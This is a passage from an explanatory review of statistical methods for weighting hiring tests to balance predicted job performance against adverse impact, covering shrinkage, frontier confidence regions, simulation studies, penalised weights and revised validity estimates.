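|---|---|---|---|
| Most valid | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.31 → 0.31 |
| Middle | 0.51 → 0.49 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.09 → 0.75 |
| Most diverse | 0.20 → 0.20 | −0.12 → 0 | 1.61 → 1.00 |

In the middle of the frontier, the correction hardly changes validity, but an employer who expected to clear the four-fifths threshold comfortably should now expect to miss it. With 600 applicants, 100 of them from the minority group, and 90 jobs, the correction lowers the expected number of minority hires from about 16 to about 12.

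### Why a near-zero group difference is mostly noise

Both ends of the frontier are estimated from the same 40 people, but the end that best predicts performance loses only about a twentieth of its value, while the most diverse end loses all of it. The correlation of 0.78 with performance is far too large for luck to explain. If four tests had no relation to performance, regression weights fitted to 40 people would still produce an R² of about 0.10 on average (4 divided by 39), but the sample's R² is 0.61. At the most diverse end, the squared correlation with group is only 0.014, which is below the average of about 0.026 that one test unrelated to group would produce by chance.

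It looks even weaker because the search covered five tests. If five uncorrelated tests all had a true group difference of zero, the one that most favoured the minority group in a sample of 40 would have a correlation of about −0.19 on average. If the sample has the same mix as the applicants, it contains only about seven minority members, so the group difference of about a third of a standard deviation has a standard error of about 0.42 standard deviations.

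Subtracting a fixed amount from a squared correlation shrinks a small correlation more than a large one. Subtracting 0.05, for example, reduces a correlation of 0.78 to 0.75 but reduces 0.22 to zero. Employers who want diversity look for a composite with almost no group difference, which is where noise is largest relative to any real effect.

The formula handles this region awkwardly. The code calculates how much the size of the group correlation shrinks, then moves the correlation by that amount to the minority group's disadvantage. If the most diverse point were at exactly zero, it would therefore get no correction, although chance would have helped it just as much. A point at 0.15, with one test and the same 40 people, would go to 0.30. An employer who wants the majority group's advantage to be as small as possible has no reason to treat zero differently, so the corrected 0.75 is probably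 more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

### What learning theory guarantees

Statistical learning theory provides bounds on the gap between sample and population performance that hold, with high probability, for every model in a class at once. In *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, Súkeník and Lampert (2022) assume such a bound for each objective separately and derive what follows for several objectives together. Each objective is a loss, so lower is better.

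If no model's estimate is off by more than some amount C on any objective, then no weighted sum of those objectives (with importances that add up to 1) is off by more than C either. The model that looks best on the sum is then within 2C of the true best, because its own estimate may be too high by C and the true best model's too low by C. This holds for all weighted sums at once, so a developer can try a thousand different sets of importances without weakening the guarantee. C still grows with the number of weights on the tests or parameters in the model.

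For every truly Pareto-optimal model, the estimated frontier is guaranteed to include a model that is at most 2C worse on every objective. But it can also include models that are far from the true frontier.

Súkeník and Lampert prove this with an example in which the labels are coin flips. The objectives are to predict the labels and to keep the prediction rule simple, measured by how often its answer changes as the input varies. No rule can be right more than half the time, so only the simplest rules are truly Pareto-optimal. In a sample, though, more complicated rules fit the coin flips better, so the estimated frontier includes many of them. An employer who weighs validity against the cost of testing could make the same mistake. Each useless test seems to add a little validity, so the estimated frontier includes expensive batteries of tests that predict no better than cheap ones.

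The reverse guarantee does hold if the true frontier meets every ray from the origin, but Súkeník and Lampert expect few real problems to satisfy this condition. This condition fails, for example, if one of the losses cannot reach zero.

When a model has many parameters and few labelled examples, statisticians usually add a penalty that favours simple solutions. *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail when there are several objectives. It considers two prediction tasks, each depending on just one of d variables. For either task alone, a standard penalty keeps the squared error proportional to log(d)/n, where n is the number of labelled examples. For a compromise between the two, any method that penalises the weighted sum directly has a worst-case error at least proportional to d/n. With 1,000 variables, log(d) is only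 about 7, so the error for the compromise can be far larger.

The reason is that a compromise between two simple solutions need not be simple. If the variables correlate differently in the two tasks, the best compromise may use all of them. Wegel and colleagues therefore estimate each task's simple structure first, then compute the compromises. Unlabelled examples also help their method, because they show how the variables correlate. The equivalent in hiring is applicants who took the tests but were not hired. With four or five tests, however, d is so small that this result gives little reason to avoid penalised weights in hiring.

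### Confidence regions for a whole frontier

A corrected frontier is still a single curve, and an employer may want to know how far off it could be. Economists have worked this out for algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups, such as whether to grant a loan. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Design*, define a fairness-accuracy frontier for such algorithms. An algorithm is on this frontier if no other algorithm can reduce either group's errors or the gap between the groups without increasing another of the three.

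Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show how to estimate this frontier from data. Their method relies on the set of achievable error pairs being convex, which it is because one can always randomise between two algorithms. A convex set's *support function*, which gives how far the set extends in each direction, describes it fully. Each direction corresponds to one way of weighting the two groups' errors, so the support function gives the best weighted sum for every weighting, and the optimism inequality holds for these same sums.

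Liu and Molinari prove that in large samples the error in the estimated support function behaves like a Gaussian process. The error in each direction follows a bell curve, and a statistician can estimate how errors in different directions are correlated and simulate them together. The simulations give a margin that contains the largest error over all directions 95% of the time, which the statistician can draw around the whole boundary. Margins set separately for each point would be too narrow, because with many points at least one is likely to fall outside its margin.

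The same approach can test whether a particular algorithm is on the frontier by checking whether any achievable outcome is strictly better. If one is, a less discriminatory alternative exists, which an applicant who challenges a hiring procedure in court may have to show. Testing every candidate point and keeping those that pass is another way to build a confidence region.

A further difficulty is that employers observe job performance only for the people they hire. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend the method to such cases in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. If selection depends only on the recorded data and chance, each person with an observed outcome can stand in for similar people whose outcomes are missing. Someone who had a 25% chance of selection counts four times. Liu, Molinari and Velez also split the sample so that the models used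 for each person are fitted on other people's data, which removes one source of optimism.

This does not work if an interviewer relied on impressions that nobody wrote down. For that case, Liu and colleagues look for conclusions that hold for every possible set of missing outcomes, measuring accuracy by wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates. Sometimes the existing algorithm is off the frontier for every such set. They then construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

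These confidence regions rest on large-sample theory, so they may be unreliable for an employer with 40 people. Fallah and colleagues give finite-sample bounds that hold along the entire frontier at once. In their linear model, the gap between the intended and achieved errors shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size. An employer with thousands of majority applicants but only a few dozen minority applicants therefore still has an imprecise frontier.

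## How much of the trade-off survives in simulated hiring

The formulas for shrinkage rely on large samples or simplifying assumptions, so researchers have also tested Pareto-optimal weights by simulation. They set the true validities and group differences, generate applicants, and compare any set of weights with the true frontier. Real data rarely allow this comparison because, as De Corte, Sackett and Lievens (2019) point out in *Robustness, sensitivity and sampling variability of Pareto-optimal selection system solutions*, data sets hardly ever include the job performance of everyone who applied.

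### Optimal weights with the wrong inputs

In 2007, De Corte and colleagues examined what happens to optimal weights when the validities, correlations and group differences used to compute them are wrong. They took 19 of the 21 points on the frontier of their four-test example, leaving out the two ends. For each point, they also sampled weightings that were worse on both performance and the adverse impact ratio when the inputs were correct. Then they repeatedly drew a new value for every input, between half and one and a half times the original. The group difference on the cognitive test, for example, could range from 0.50 to 1.50.

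With the new inputs, the optimal weights still beat the inferior ones on both objectives in 61% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the point, and did worse on both in 1% to 3%. In most of the others, each weighting was better on one objective. De Corte and colleagues also compared the weightings on a weighted sum of the objectives, using the relative importance that each point implies. The optimal weights gave the higher sum in 87% to 89% of comparisons near the high-performance end and 97% to 98% near the diverse end.

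So moderately wrong inputs seldom turn a good choice into a bad one. But this test was fairly easy to pass, because some of the inferior weightings were already far inside the frontier.

The 2019 paper by De Corte and colleagues summarises two later studies that varied the inputs in similar ways. Their own 2011 study found that unit weights stayed ahead of inferior weightings about as reliably as optimal weights did. But unit and optimal weights were each compared with a different set of weightings, so the result cannot show that unit weights are as good. Wee, Newman and Joseph (2014) compared unit and optimal weights directly, at equal performance, and found that the diversity gain from optimal weights remained substantial when the inputs changed.

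### Sample size and type of test

A simulation can measure shrinkage only if it fits the weights to a sample. In *Diversity Shrinkage*, Song, Wee and Newman drew many calibration samples, computed a frontier from each and applied the resulting weights to 10,000 simulated applicants, enough to stand in for the whole population. They varied the size of the calibration samples and the kind of tests. Some composites mixed cognitive tests with noncognitive ones, such as personality questionnaires, while others combined only subtests of specific cognitive abilities.

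Diversity shrinkage was sizable for the mixed tests in calibration samples of up to 500 people, but typically negligible for the cognitive subtests in samples of at least 100. Validity shrank much less than diversity, and its shrinkage was close to negligible with at least 100 people.

The two kinds of test probably differ because one can get closer to a group difference of zero. According to De Corte and colleagues, diversity shrank most when some of the tests had small group differences. A mixed set usually includes at least one such test, and weights chosen to increase diversity rely heavily on it, which brings the overall group difference close to zero, where noise dominates. Cognitive subtests tend to have larger group differences, so a sampling error of the same size matters less.

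*Diversity Shrinkage* also found the largest losses where the optimal weights were forecast to increase diversity the most, so forecasts of large gains deserve the most doubt. Even so, optimal weights fitted to at least 100 people typically outperformed unit weights on new applicants. An employer with 300 staff and a mixed set of tests could therefore get a badly wrong forecast for weights that are still worth using.

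### Shrinkage and proportional achievement

De Corte and colleagues argue with a small example that shrinkage is the wrong measure for judging weights. An employer uses five tests (cognitive ability, interview, conscientiousness, biodata and integrity), one-sixth of the applicants belong to the minority group, and the employer hires 15% of applicants. The simulation draws 10,000 calibration samples of only 40 people, computes ten points on each sample's frontier, and applies the weights to the whole population. It measures diversity by the minority selection rate. The table shows the average results at the two ends of the frontier.

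| | Weights for performance only | Weights for diversity only |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated minority selection rate | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Achieved minority selection rate | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Shrinkage | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Worst and best possible rate at the same validity | 0.05 and 0.08 | 0.06 and 0.14 |
| Proportional achievement on diversity | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Diversity shrinks more than four times as much with the weights for diversity as with the weights for performance, yet the weights for diversity keep far more of the diversity that was possible. Suppose 600 people, 100 of them from the minority group, apply for 90 jobs. With the weights for diversity, the employer expects 21 minority hires and gets 12, but no weighting with the same validity could have produced more than 14, and a bad one would have produced 6. With the weights for performance, the employer expects 8 and gets 6, which is close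 to the fewest possible.

An employer can use shrinkage to judge how far to distrust a forecast. In this example, the forecast for the most diverse weights corresponds to an adverse impact ratio of about 1.5, but the achieved ratio is about 0.77. A manager who has assured the company's lawyers that hiring will pass the four-fifths rule needs to know about that drop, and a proportional achievement of 0.75 would not reveal it. Proportional achievement measures how good the weights are compared with the alternatives in the new setting, which an employer needs to know when deciding whether to use the weights at all.

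De Corte and colleagues are right that low shrinkage doesn't mean the weights are good. Random weights have no shrinkage on average because they aren't fitted to any data. In their supplementary simulations, weights with more shrinkage on an objective usually had higher achievement on it, though the relationship was not steady.

De Corte and colleagues' own measure, proportional achievement, also has weaknesses. It is too sensitive to small changes when the best and worst possible results are close together. At the performance end of the example, the best and worst possible selection rates are only 0.03 apart. If the achieved rate were 0.065 instead of 0.06, proportional achievement would rise from 0.33 to 0.50, although the employer would hire only one more of every 200 minority applicants. At the endpoint of the frontier, the best and worst results are the same, and De Corte and colleagues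 set the value to 1.

Proportional achievement also does not measure whether employers get the balance they chose. Suppose an employer picks weighting C from the 2007 example, expecting a performance of 0.66 and a ratio of 0.65, with 27 Black hires. On new applicants, the weighting instead produces the results of weighting A, a performance of 0.78 and a ratio of 0.30, with 14 Black hires. Both results are on the frontier, so if the frontier has not moved, proportional achievement is still a perfect 1.

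The same result can get two very different scores, depending on which objective is held constant. In one simulated pool of 250 applicants, De Corte and colleagues applied a set of optimal weights that gave an average performance of 1.09 and a minority selection rate of 0.16. At that selection rate, performance could have ranged from 0.51 to 1.20, so the weights scored 0.84 on a scale from the lowest possible value (0) to the highest (1). At that performance, the selection rate could have ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, so they scored only 0.36.

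### Testing optimal weights under 3,888 conditions

The main simulation in the 2019 paper is much larger and also covers hiring in several stages. De Corte and colleagues began with 18 hiring situations, combining three sets of tests, three selection rates (10%, 20% and 40%) and two applicant mixes (80% or 50% from the majority group). The first set is a government aptitude battery of nine tests, all taken at once. The second has nine other ability tests, taken in two stages. The third has the five mixed tests from the 40-person example, taken in up to three stages.

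For each situation they computed 24 hiring systems from the assumed test statistics. Four were Pareto-optimal, at four levels of diversity. Another 16 were deliberately inferior, achieving only 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the possible range in performance at the same four levels of diversity. The last four used unit weights on some or all of the tests.

Then they made the real hiring conditions differ from the assumed ones in five ways:

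- The test scores and job performance followed a bell curve, a moderately skewed distribution or a heavily skewed one.
- The true group averages and correlations were the same as assumed, moderately different or strongly different. A strong difference meant about 0.20 for the averages and 0.10 for the correlations.
- The employer hired the planned share of applicants, half as many again or half as many.
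- The mix of majority and minority applicants was as planned, or it switched from 80% majority to 50% or the reverse.
- The pool had 80, 250, 800 or 2,500 applicants.

Combining these conditions with the 18 situations gives 3,888 cases, and De Corte and colleagues simulated 500 applicant pools for each. In every pool, they searched for the best and worst possible average performance at the minority selection rate each system had produced. They could not do the same for diversity because the search gave unreliable answers. The measure would also often have been undefined in small pools, where the best and worst possible selection rates can be identical. All the results below therefore concern performance, with diversity held equal.

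| Condition | Optimal weights | Unit weights |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.661 | 0.502 |
| 80 applicants | 0.612 | 0.519 |
| 250 applicants | 0.625 | 0.494 |
| 800 applicants | 0.671 | 0.492 |
| 2,500 applicants | 0.736 | 0.505 |
| Lowest diversity level | 0.746 | 0.515 |
| Second level | 0.715 | 0.536 |
| Third level | 0.646 | 0.559 |
| Highest diversity level | 0.538 | 0.399 |
| Nine aptitude tests, one stage | 0.619 | 0.516 |
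| Nine ability tests, two stages | 0.612 | 0.457 |
| Five mixed tests, up to three stages | 0.753 | 0.535 |

The optimal systems had a proportional achievement of 1 by definition under the assumed conditions, but this fell to 0.661 on average in the simulated pools. The drop isn't shrinkage from fitting weights to a small sample, because the weights came from population figures, which were exactly right in a third of the conditions.

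Much of the fall probably comes from the standard of comparison. The search for the best possible system in each pool used those applicants' job performance, so it could exploit chance patterns among them. No weights chosen in advance can match that, even if they are the best weights for the population. The same hindsight makes the worst possible system worse than any that could be planned in advance. The systems that De Corte and colleagues designed to score 0 scored 0.287 instead. Chance therefore narrowed the gap between the systems designed to be best and worst from 1 to 0.37.

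The optimal systems did better in larger applicant pools, where luck matters less. Luck still had a strong effect with 2,500 applicants. Achievement was below 0.52 in a tenth of those pools and above 0.92 in another tenth. Across all the optimal systems, the nine design factors that varied accounted for less than half of the variation in achievement, and the rest came from differences between pools drawn under identical conditions.

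Diversity level accounted for about 20% of the variation, the set of tests for 15% and pool size for 6.5%. Systems that favoured performance kept more of the possible performance. In supplementary simulations with unlimited applicants, systems that favoured diversity also kept more of the possible diversity. Weights therefore preserve the largest share of what is possible on the objective they favour, even though forecasts for that objective shrink most.

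De Corte and colleagues suggest that the five mixed tests did best because there were fewer of them. The range of possible results may also have mattered. In the aptitude battery, every composite had to be at least as valid as the best single test, which ruled out poor weightings. This left the best and worst results close together, so the same amount of chance variation was larger relative to the gap between them. The results for the systems designed to be worst fit this explanation, since they achieved 0.436 with the aptitude battery but only 0.144 with the mixed tests.

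Skewed scores, a different applicant mix, a different hiring rate and different test statistics, the other four ways in which conditions could differ from the plan, each accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The result for skewed scores is reassuring because employers can seldom check whether scores follow a bell curve. The result for test statistics is less reassuring because the simulation counted a difference of 0.20 as strong, and published figures can differ by more than that. The two sets that De Corte and colleagues used in 2007 and 2008 differ by 0.28 in the group difference for cognitive ability and by 0.24 for biodata. The simulated applicants also never dropped out or turned down an offer. Dropouts and refusals could change who is hired if they are most common among the best applicants.

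### Optimal weights against unit weights

On average, the optimal systems scored 0.16 higher than the unit-weighted ones in proportional achievement, or 0.10 standard deviations in the performance of the people hired. The minority selection rate was almost the same (0.166 and 0.164), so the gain did not come from less diverse hiring. When both systems hired from the same pool, the optimal one had the higher achievement 75% of the time.

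A lead of 0.10 standard deviations is modest but real. De Corte and colleagues compare it to replacing a test with a validity of 0.30 with one with a validity of 0.42, when the employer hires 20% of applicants. That looks too generous, because the top 20% of a bell curve average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so such a replacement would be worth 0.12 × 1.40, or 0.17 standard deviations. A lead of 0.10 is equivalent to raising validity from 0.30 to about 0.37.

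Judged directly on the two objectives, the optimal system gave a better trade-off (better on one objective and at least as good on the other) in 48% of comparisons and a worse one in 12%. In the remaining 40%, each system did better on one objective. An employer who tried both systems in a single round of hiring often couldn't tell which was better without deciding how much each objective matters.

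The optimal weights outperformed unit weights on average at every pool size, at every diversity level and with every set of tests. Their lead grew from 0.09 with 80 applicants to 0.23 with 2,500. Unit weights also gave results that varied more from pool to pool, although their defenders often expect them to be more robust.

Two features of the design favoured the optimal weights, though. First, these weights did not have to be estimated from a sample, and the usual argument for unit weights is that samples are too small to estimate anything better. Second, the unit-weighted systems had to span four levels of diversity, so they may not have been the best unit-weighted systems possible. One of them achieved only 64% of the possible range in performance even when the assumed conditions held.

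### When fixed weights are good enough

Employers usually choose weights using data from one limited group of people and apply them to another. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2022), in *A comprehensive examination of the cross-validity...*, simulated this case, in which chance can distort both the choice of weights and the result. With applicant pools of about 100 or more, optimal weights typically had higher proportional achievement on average than the corresponding fixed weights. But even with pools of 500, some fixed weights could match them.

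A rough calculation shows how both can be true. By the approximation for uncorrelated tests, fitted weights lose about (k − 1) / (2NR) in validity on new people, with k tests, N people in the calibration sample and a best possible validity of R. Fixed weights lose a constant amount L, which depends on how far they are from the best weights and not on the sample. Fitting starts to pay when the first loss falls below the second:

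N > (k − 1) / (2RL)

With five tests and an R of 0.42, fixed weights that lose 0.05 are worth replacing once the employer has data on about 95 people. That number rises to about 240 if the weights lose only 0.02, and to about 475 if they lose 0.01. An employer therefore needs to know how close the available fixed weights come to the frontier.

In the 2007 example, equal weights on some combinations of tests come very close to the best validity that any weighting could reach at the same composite d. The table compares the two for various combinations of the example's four tests.

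| Tests with equal weight | Composite d | Validity | Best validity at that d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Interview, conscientiousness, biodata | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Interview, biodata | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Interview, conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Equal weights on the interview and conscientiousness are Pareto-optimal, falling between the 12th and 13th of the 21 points that De Corte and colleagues computed. Equal weights on the interview and biodata lose less than 0.01. An employer with 200 people in the calibration sample would probably do as well with either pair as with fitted weights, and could explain the choice to applicants briefly.

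These combinations are good because of which tests they include. Leaving out the cognitive test achieves most of what the optimal weights achieve by reducing its weight to zero. Weighting all four tests equally also gives a validity of 0.48, but with a d of 0.65, which the best weights would lower to about 0.52 at the same validity.

The employer still has to know which tests to leave out. Four tests allow 15 equally weighted combinations, and an employer who tries all 15 on a small sample and keeps the one that performs best is still fitting weights, though with far less room to overfit. De Corte and colleagues offer a procedure for deciding which fixed weights are likely to hold up as well as optimal ones. If published evidence is enough to choose the tests, the employer may not need a local sample.

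### Penalised weights

Between free fitting and fixed weights there is a middle course, which is to fit the weights but make extreme ones costly. The regularisation method of Song and colleagues, which they published alongside their shrinkage formula, adapts the *elastic net*, a standard technique in machine learning. CVXR's *Elastic Net*, a guide to the technique in a program for solving optimisation problems, gives the penalty in this form:

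penalty = λ × [ (1 − α)/2 × (w₁² + w₂² + …) + α × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) ]

The program adds this penalty to the prediction error and searches for the weights with the lowest total. A higher λ (lambda) increases the penalty on all weights, and α (alpha) sets the mix of two kinds of penalty. At α = 0 the penalty uses only the squares of the weights, which is called ridge regression, and at α = 1 it uses only their absolute values, which is called the lasso. The lasso can reduce a weight to zero and so drop a test, while ridge regression normally keeps every test.

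Whether a penalty helps depends on the tests. The invented pair used earlier has true validities of 0.30 each and sample validities of 0.38 and 0.22. If the two tests correlate 0.5, ordinary regression weights them 9 to 1, which gives a validity of 0.31 with new applicants. Ridge regression with λ = 1 lowers the ratio to 2.6 to 1 and raises the validity to 0.34, nearly the 0.35 that equal weights would give.

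If the two tests are uncorrelated, ridge regression shrinks both weights in proportion, so every applicant keeps the same rank. The lasso with λ = 0.1 instead subtracts 0.1 from each weight, leaving 0.28 and 0.12. This increases the first test's relative weight and lowers validity from 0.41 to 0.39. The same step would have helped if the second test had been useless. An employer can't know in advance which case applies, so the method has to learn λ and α from the data.

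The software that accompanies the method does this in a function called *cvParetoElnet*, using cross-validation within the calibration sample. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Divide the people in the sample into five groups.
2. Pick a pair of values for λ and α, compute penalised weights from four of the groups, and judge them on the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each group has served once as the test, and average the results.
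4. Do the same for every other pair of values, and keep the pair that did best.

The example in the manual uses λ values of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and α values of 0 and 1, which makes eight pairs. The program computes a whole frontier five times for each pair. It still uses normal-boundary intersection, in a version called *NBI_Elnet*.

Cross-validation requires each person's test scores, performance rating and group. An employer who has only published validities and correlations can compute an ordinary frontier but cannot use them to choose the penalty. The software's *ParetoElnet* function also lets the user set λ and α by hand. Its default λ is zero, which gives an ordinary, unpenalised frontier.

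A penalty should help most in small samples, but the right penalty is also hardest to choose there. Splitting 40 people into five groups puts eight in each, and if a sixth of the sample belongs to the minority group, each has only one or two minority members. That is too few to judge the difference between majority and minority scores on a composite. The program can repeat the split with different groups, which reduces the effect of chance in any one split but adds no new people. The function also returns one λ and one α for the entire frontier, although noise affects the diverse end much more than the performance end, so a penalty strong enough for the diverse end may be too strong for the performance end.

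Speer, Hickman and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection*, tested a related method that Rottman and colleagues proposed in 2023. It adds a second penalty to ridge regression, for group differences in the predicted scores, so the weights trade prediction error against overfitting and adverse impact. Their simulations varied the number of tests, the validities, the group differences, the size of the calibration sample and its share of minority members. They also compared scoring by test with scoring by item, in which every question gets its own weight.

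The new method often matched the validity of ridge regression, ordinary regression and unit weights, with consistently less risk of adverse impact. It outperformed Pareto-optimal weights computed by normal-boundary intersection only when samples were very small, below about 150 people, and scoring was at the item level. One would expect a penalty to help there, because the loss from fitting grows with the number of weights, and five questionnaires of ten questions each need 50 weights instead of five. Normal-boundary intersection also became slow with that many weights. An employer with a handful of test scores and a few hundred people has less reason to switch to the new method.

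These penalties all pull the weights towards zero, a target chosen for convenience rather than based on evidence. *Diversity tradeoff curves in personnel selection* (Tang, 2023) compares ways to use evidence from outside the local sample. The simplest is to compute the frontier from a meta-analysis, which pools many studies, instead of a local sample. A Bayesian version starts from the findings of earlier studies and adjusts them using the local data. Another uses ensemble learning, which combines the predictions of several models. The paper also examines publication bias. Studies with weak results are less likely to be published, so an employer who relies on published studies may start from validities that are too high. A larger local sample corrects this only if the method gives the local data enough weight.

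## Real applicants and revised test statistics

Simulations generate applicants from statistics the researcher supplies, which real applicants may not match. Real supervisors' ratings also contain errors, and perhaps prejudices, that the simulations leave out. One large test on real applicants comes from a company that sells hiring software.

### A penalty on group differences

In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (2023), Rottman, Gardner and colleagues included the trade-off between diversity and validity when fitting a scoring model. All five worked for HireVue, which sells video-interview software, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

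The data came from interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one US organisation, which supplied performance ratings for 13,518 of those it hired. Software transcribed each applicant's answers to four questions and turned the transcript into 16,285 numbers, most of which record only whether the applicant used a particular word. With so many predictors, a model can pick up group membership by accident. If men receive lower ratings than women, for example, the phrase "my husband" will predict a higher rating simply because most people who say it are women.

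The fitting procedure looks for the weights with the lowest total cost:

total cost = prediction error + α × (sum of squared weights) + β × (sum of squared group gaps)

The first two terms are ordinary ridge regression. For the third, the program takes each group's average predicted score, subtracts the average for all applicants and squares the result. It does this for men and women, four ethnic groups and two age groups at once. A higher β penalizes gaps more heavily, so refitting the model with different values of β gives a series of trade-offs. Applicants who were never hired have no performance rating, but they still count towards the group gaps. The program needs people's group membership only during fitting, and the finished model scores everyone with the same weights.

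Rottman and colleagues fitted the model on a random 70% of the applicants and tested it on the other 9,898. The table shows the results for those 9,898. The last column converts d into an adverse impact ratio, assuming bell-shaped scores and a cutoff that 15% of White applicants pass.

| β | Validity | Black–White d | d between under-40s and older applicants | Black–White adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
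| 0 | 0.556 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.543 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.501 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.488 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.482 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

As in the 2007 example, the first gains require the smallest sacrifice. But reaching a ratio of 0.80 lowers validity by only about 10% here, whereas it lowered expected performance by 40% with the four tests of 2007. The number of predictors probably explains much of the difference, since thousands of words offer many ways to predict the same rating. Chance doesn't explain the result, because at β = 1 the 95% confidence interval for the Black–White d runs from 0.18 to 0.30, far below the original 0.62.

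Hiring vendors commonly use the cruder method of deleting the predictors that contribute most to group differences. To test a systematic version of this, Rottman and colleagues ranked predictors by how much each one added to the group gaps relative to how much it added to the prediction, deleted the worst 100, refitted the model and repeated these steps 40 times. The Black–White d fell to 0.07, but validity fell to 0.418. The penalty gave the same d with a validity of 0.488, because it can reduce a useful predictor's weight without deleting it.

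The test has three limits. The 9,898 people came from the same pool as the people used to fit the weights, so the results show how well the weights hold up under sampling error but not how well they would work for another employer or in a later year. An algorithm inferred each applicant's group from their name and a still from the video, and it was right about ethnicity 87% of the time. The performance measure was a single rating of perceived teaching quality.

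Besides running simulations, Speer and colleagues applied the same penalty in six real assessment settings. There, validity was similar to that of other scoring methods, with less risk of adverse impact.

### What the penalty does to predictions

In the teaching data, Black teachers' performance ratings averaged 0.44 standard deviations below White teachers' ratings. A model that closes the gap in predicted scores must therefore predict higher ratings for Black applicants than supervisors will later give them. The model overpredicted these ratings by 0.13 standard deviations without the penalty and by 0.42 at β = 100. If the ratings were fair, the penalised model overestimates Black applicants' performance on average, but if the supervisors were biased, it may be closer to the truth than the ratings are. Testing on more applicants can't show which is the case, because the same supervisors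 would rate them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, prove that if an unconstrained model fails an employer's limit on adverse impact, a model forced to meet the limit will almost always have *predictive bias*. This means that the same score predicts different performance for different groups. The proof assumes unlimited data from the right population, so the bias isn't caused by shrinkage or population shift.

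Their explanation is that the model is not allowed to use race when it scores applicants, so it does better by inferring race from their answers. It raises the scores of applicants whose answers resemble those of the minority group, which puts minority applicants who answer more like the majority at a disadvantage. If the minority group has lower average performance, such an applicant may well be one of the most qualified, and might have got the job under the unconstrained model. An employer who looks only at validity and the adverse impact ratio would not notice this effect.

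### Changing the training data

Another approach changes the training data and keeps the fitting procedure the same. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, used data on 2,501 applicants to a service company. They added copies of successful Black and Hispanic applicants, or artificial applicants resembling them, until each group in the training data had the success rate they wanted. They then trained 9,702 models to predict whether the company would pass an applicant to the next stage. The data don't include job performance, so accuracy here means agreement with the company's past decisions.

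The researchers trained each model on two-thirds of the applicants and tested it on the rest, whose data they left unaltered. The most accurate type of model used both interview transcripts and questionnaires. Trained on the original data, it had a Black–White adverse impact ratio of 0.715 and an accuracy of 70.6%. When trained on data in which all three groups had equal success rates, its ratio rose only to 0.747 and its accuracy fell to 69.3%. The altered data changed what counted as success in training, but new applicants still differed in the answers the model relied on.

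A gain of 0.03 is also hard to distinguish from noise. With this many applicants, the standard error of a single ratio is about 0.04, although comparing models on the same people removes some of that error.

Machine-learning researchers had already found such gains to be fragile. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2019), Friedler and colleagues ran a range of fairness methods on many random splits of the same data, and the results varied considerably with the split. Cotter and colleagues showed the same year that a model can satisfy a fairness limit on its training data and violate it on new data. They proposed fitting the model on one part of the data and enforcing the limit on another.

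Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained many models on resampled versions of the same data and found that for some people the prediction was close to a coin toss. Once they took this into account, most of the field's standard test problems looked nearly fair even without a fairness method. Rottman and colleagues relied on one split, which is less of a worry with nearly 10,000 test applicants than it would be with the about 830 in each of Hickman's test sets.

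### New tests and the figures behind them

In *Reducing Adverse Impact by Hiring on Vocational Interests*, Wee, Newman and colleagues (2025) looked for a test that would push the whole frontier outwards, and tried measures of what people enjoy doing. They found that these measures increased diversity without reducing validity in two situations. The employer can select people who like social or conventional tasks, if the job suits people with those interests. It can also select people who dislike practical, investigative or artistic tasks, if that dislike is relevant to the job.

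These results come from published averages rather than data on real applicants, who choose jobs partly by interest. *Vocational Interests and Adverse Impact* modelled this choice and found that racial gaps in interests affect both who applies and who is hired, in ways that are not always intuitive. If most people without the relevant interest never apply, selecting on it will have less effect than the published averages suggest.

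In 2022 it turned out that many of the published validities behind such calculations were probably too high.

### Why the old validities were too high

Employers can measure performance only among the people they hire, whose test scores usually vary less than applicants' scores do. This *range restriction* lowers the correlation between test scores and performance, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that the usual correction was often far too large.

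Suppose an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test. The hires' scores vary only 60% as much as the applicants' did, so the correction multiplies the observed validity by about 1.67, raising a validity of 0.20 to 0.33. Now suppose the employer hires the top half on an interview that correlates 0.50 with the test, and tests the new staff later for research. Their scores vary about 92% as much as the applicants' would have, so the right multiplier is about 1.09, which raises a validity of 0.20 to 0.22.

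About 80% of validity studies are of the second kind, in which current employees take the test. The original applicants never took it, so these studies can't provide a correction factor. Researchers therefore took the factor from studies of the first kind and applied it to all the studies.

Correcting this mistake lowers the validity of cognitive ability tests from 0.51, the figure in a widely cited 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, to 0.31. The validity of work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, falls from 0.54 to 0.33, partly because the new estimate uses newer data. Structured interviews fall only from 0.51 to 0.42 and now rank first.

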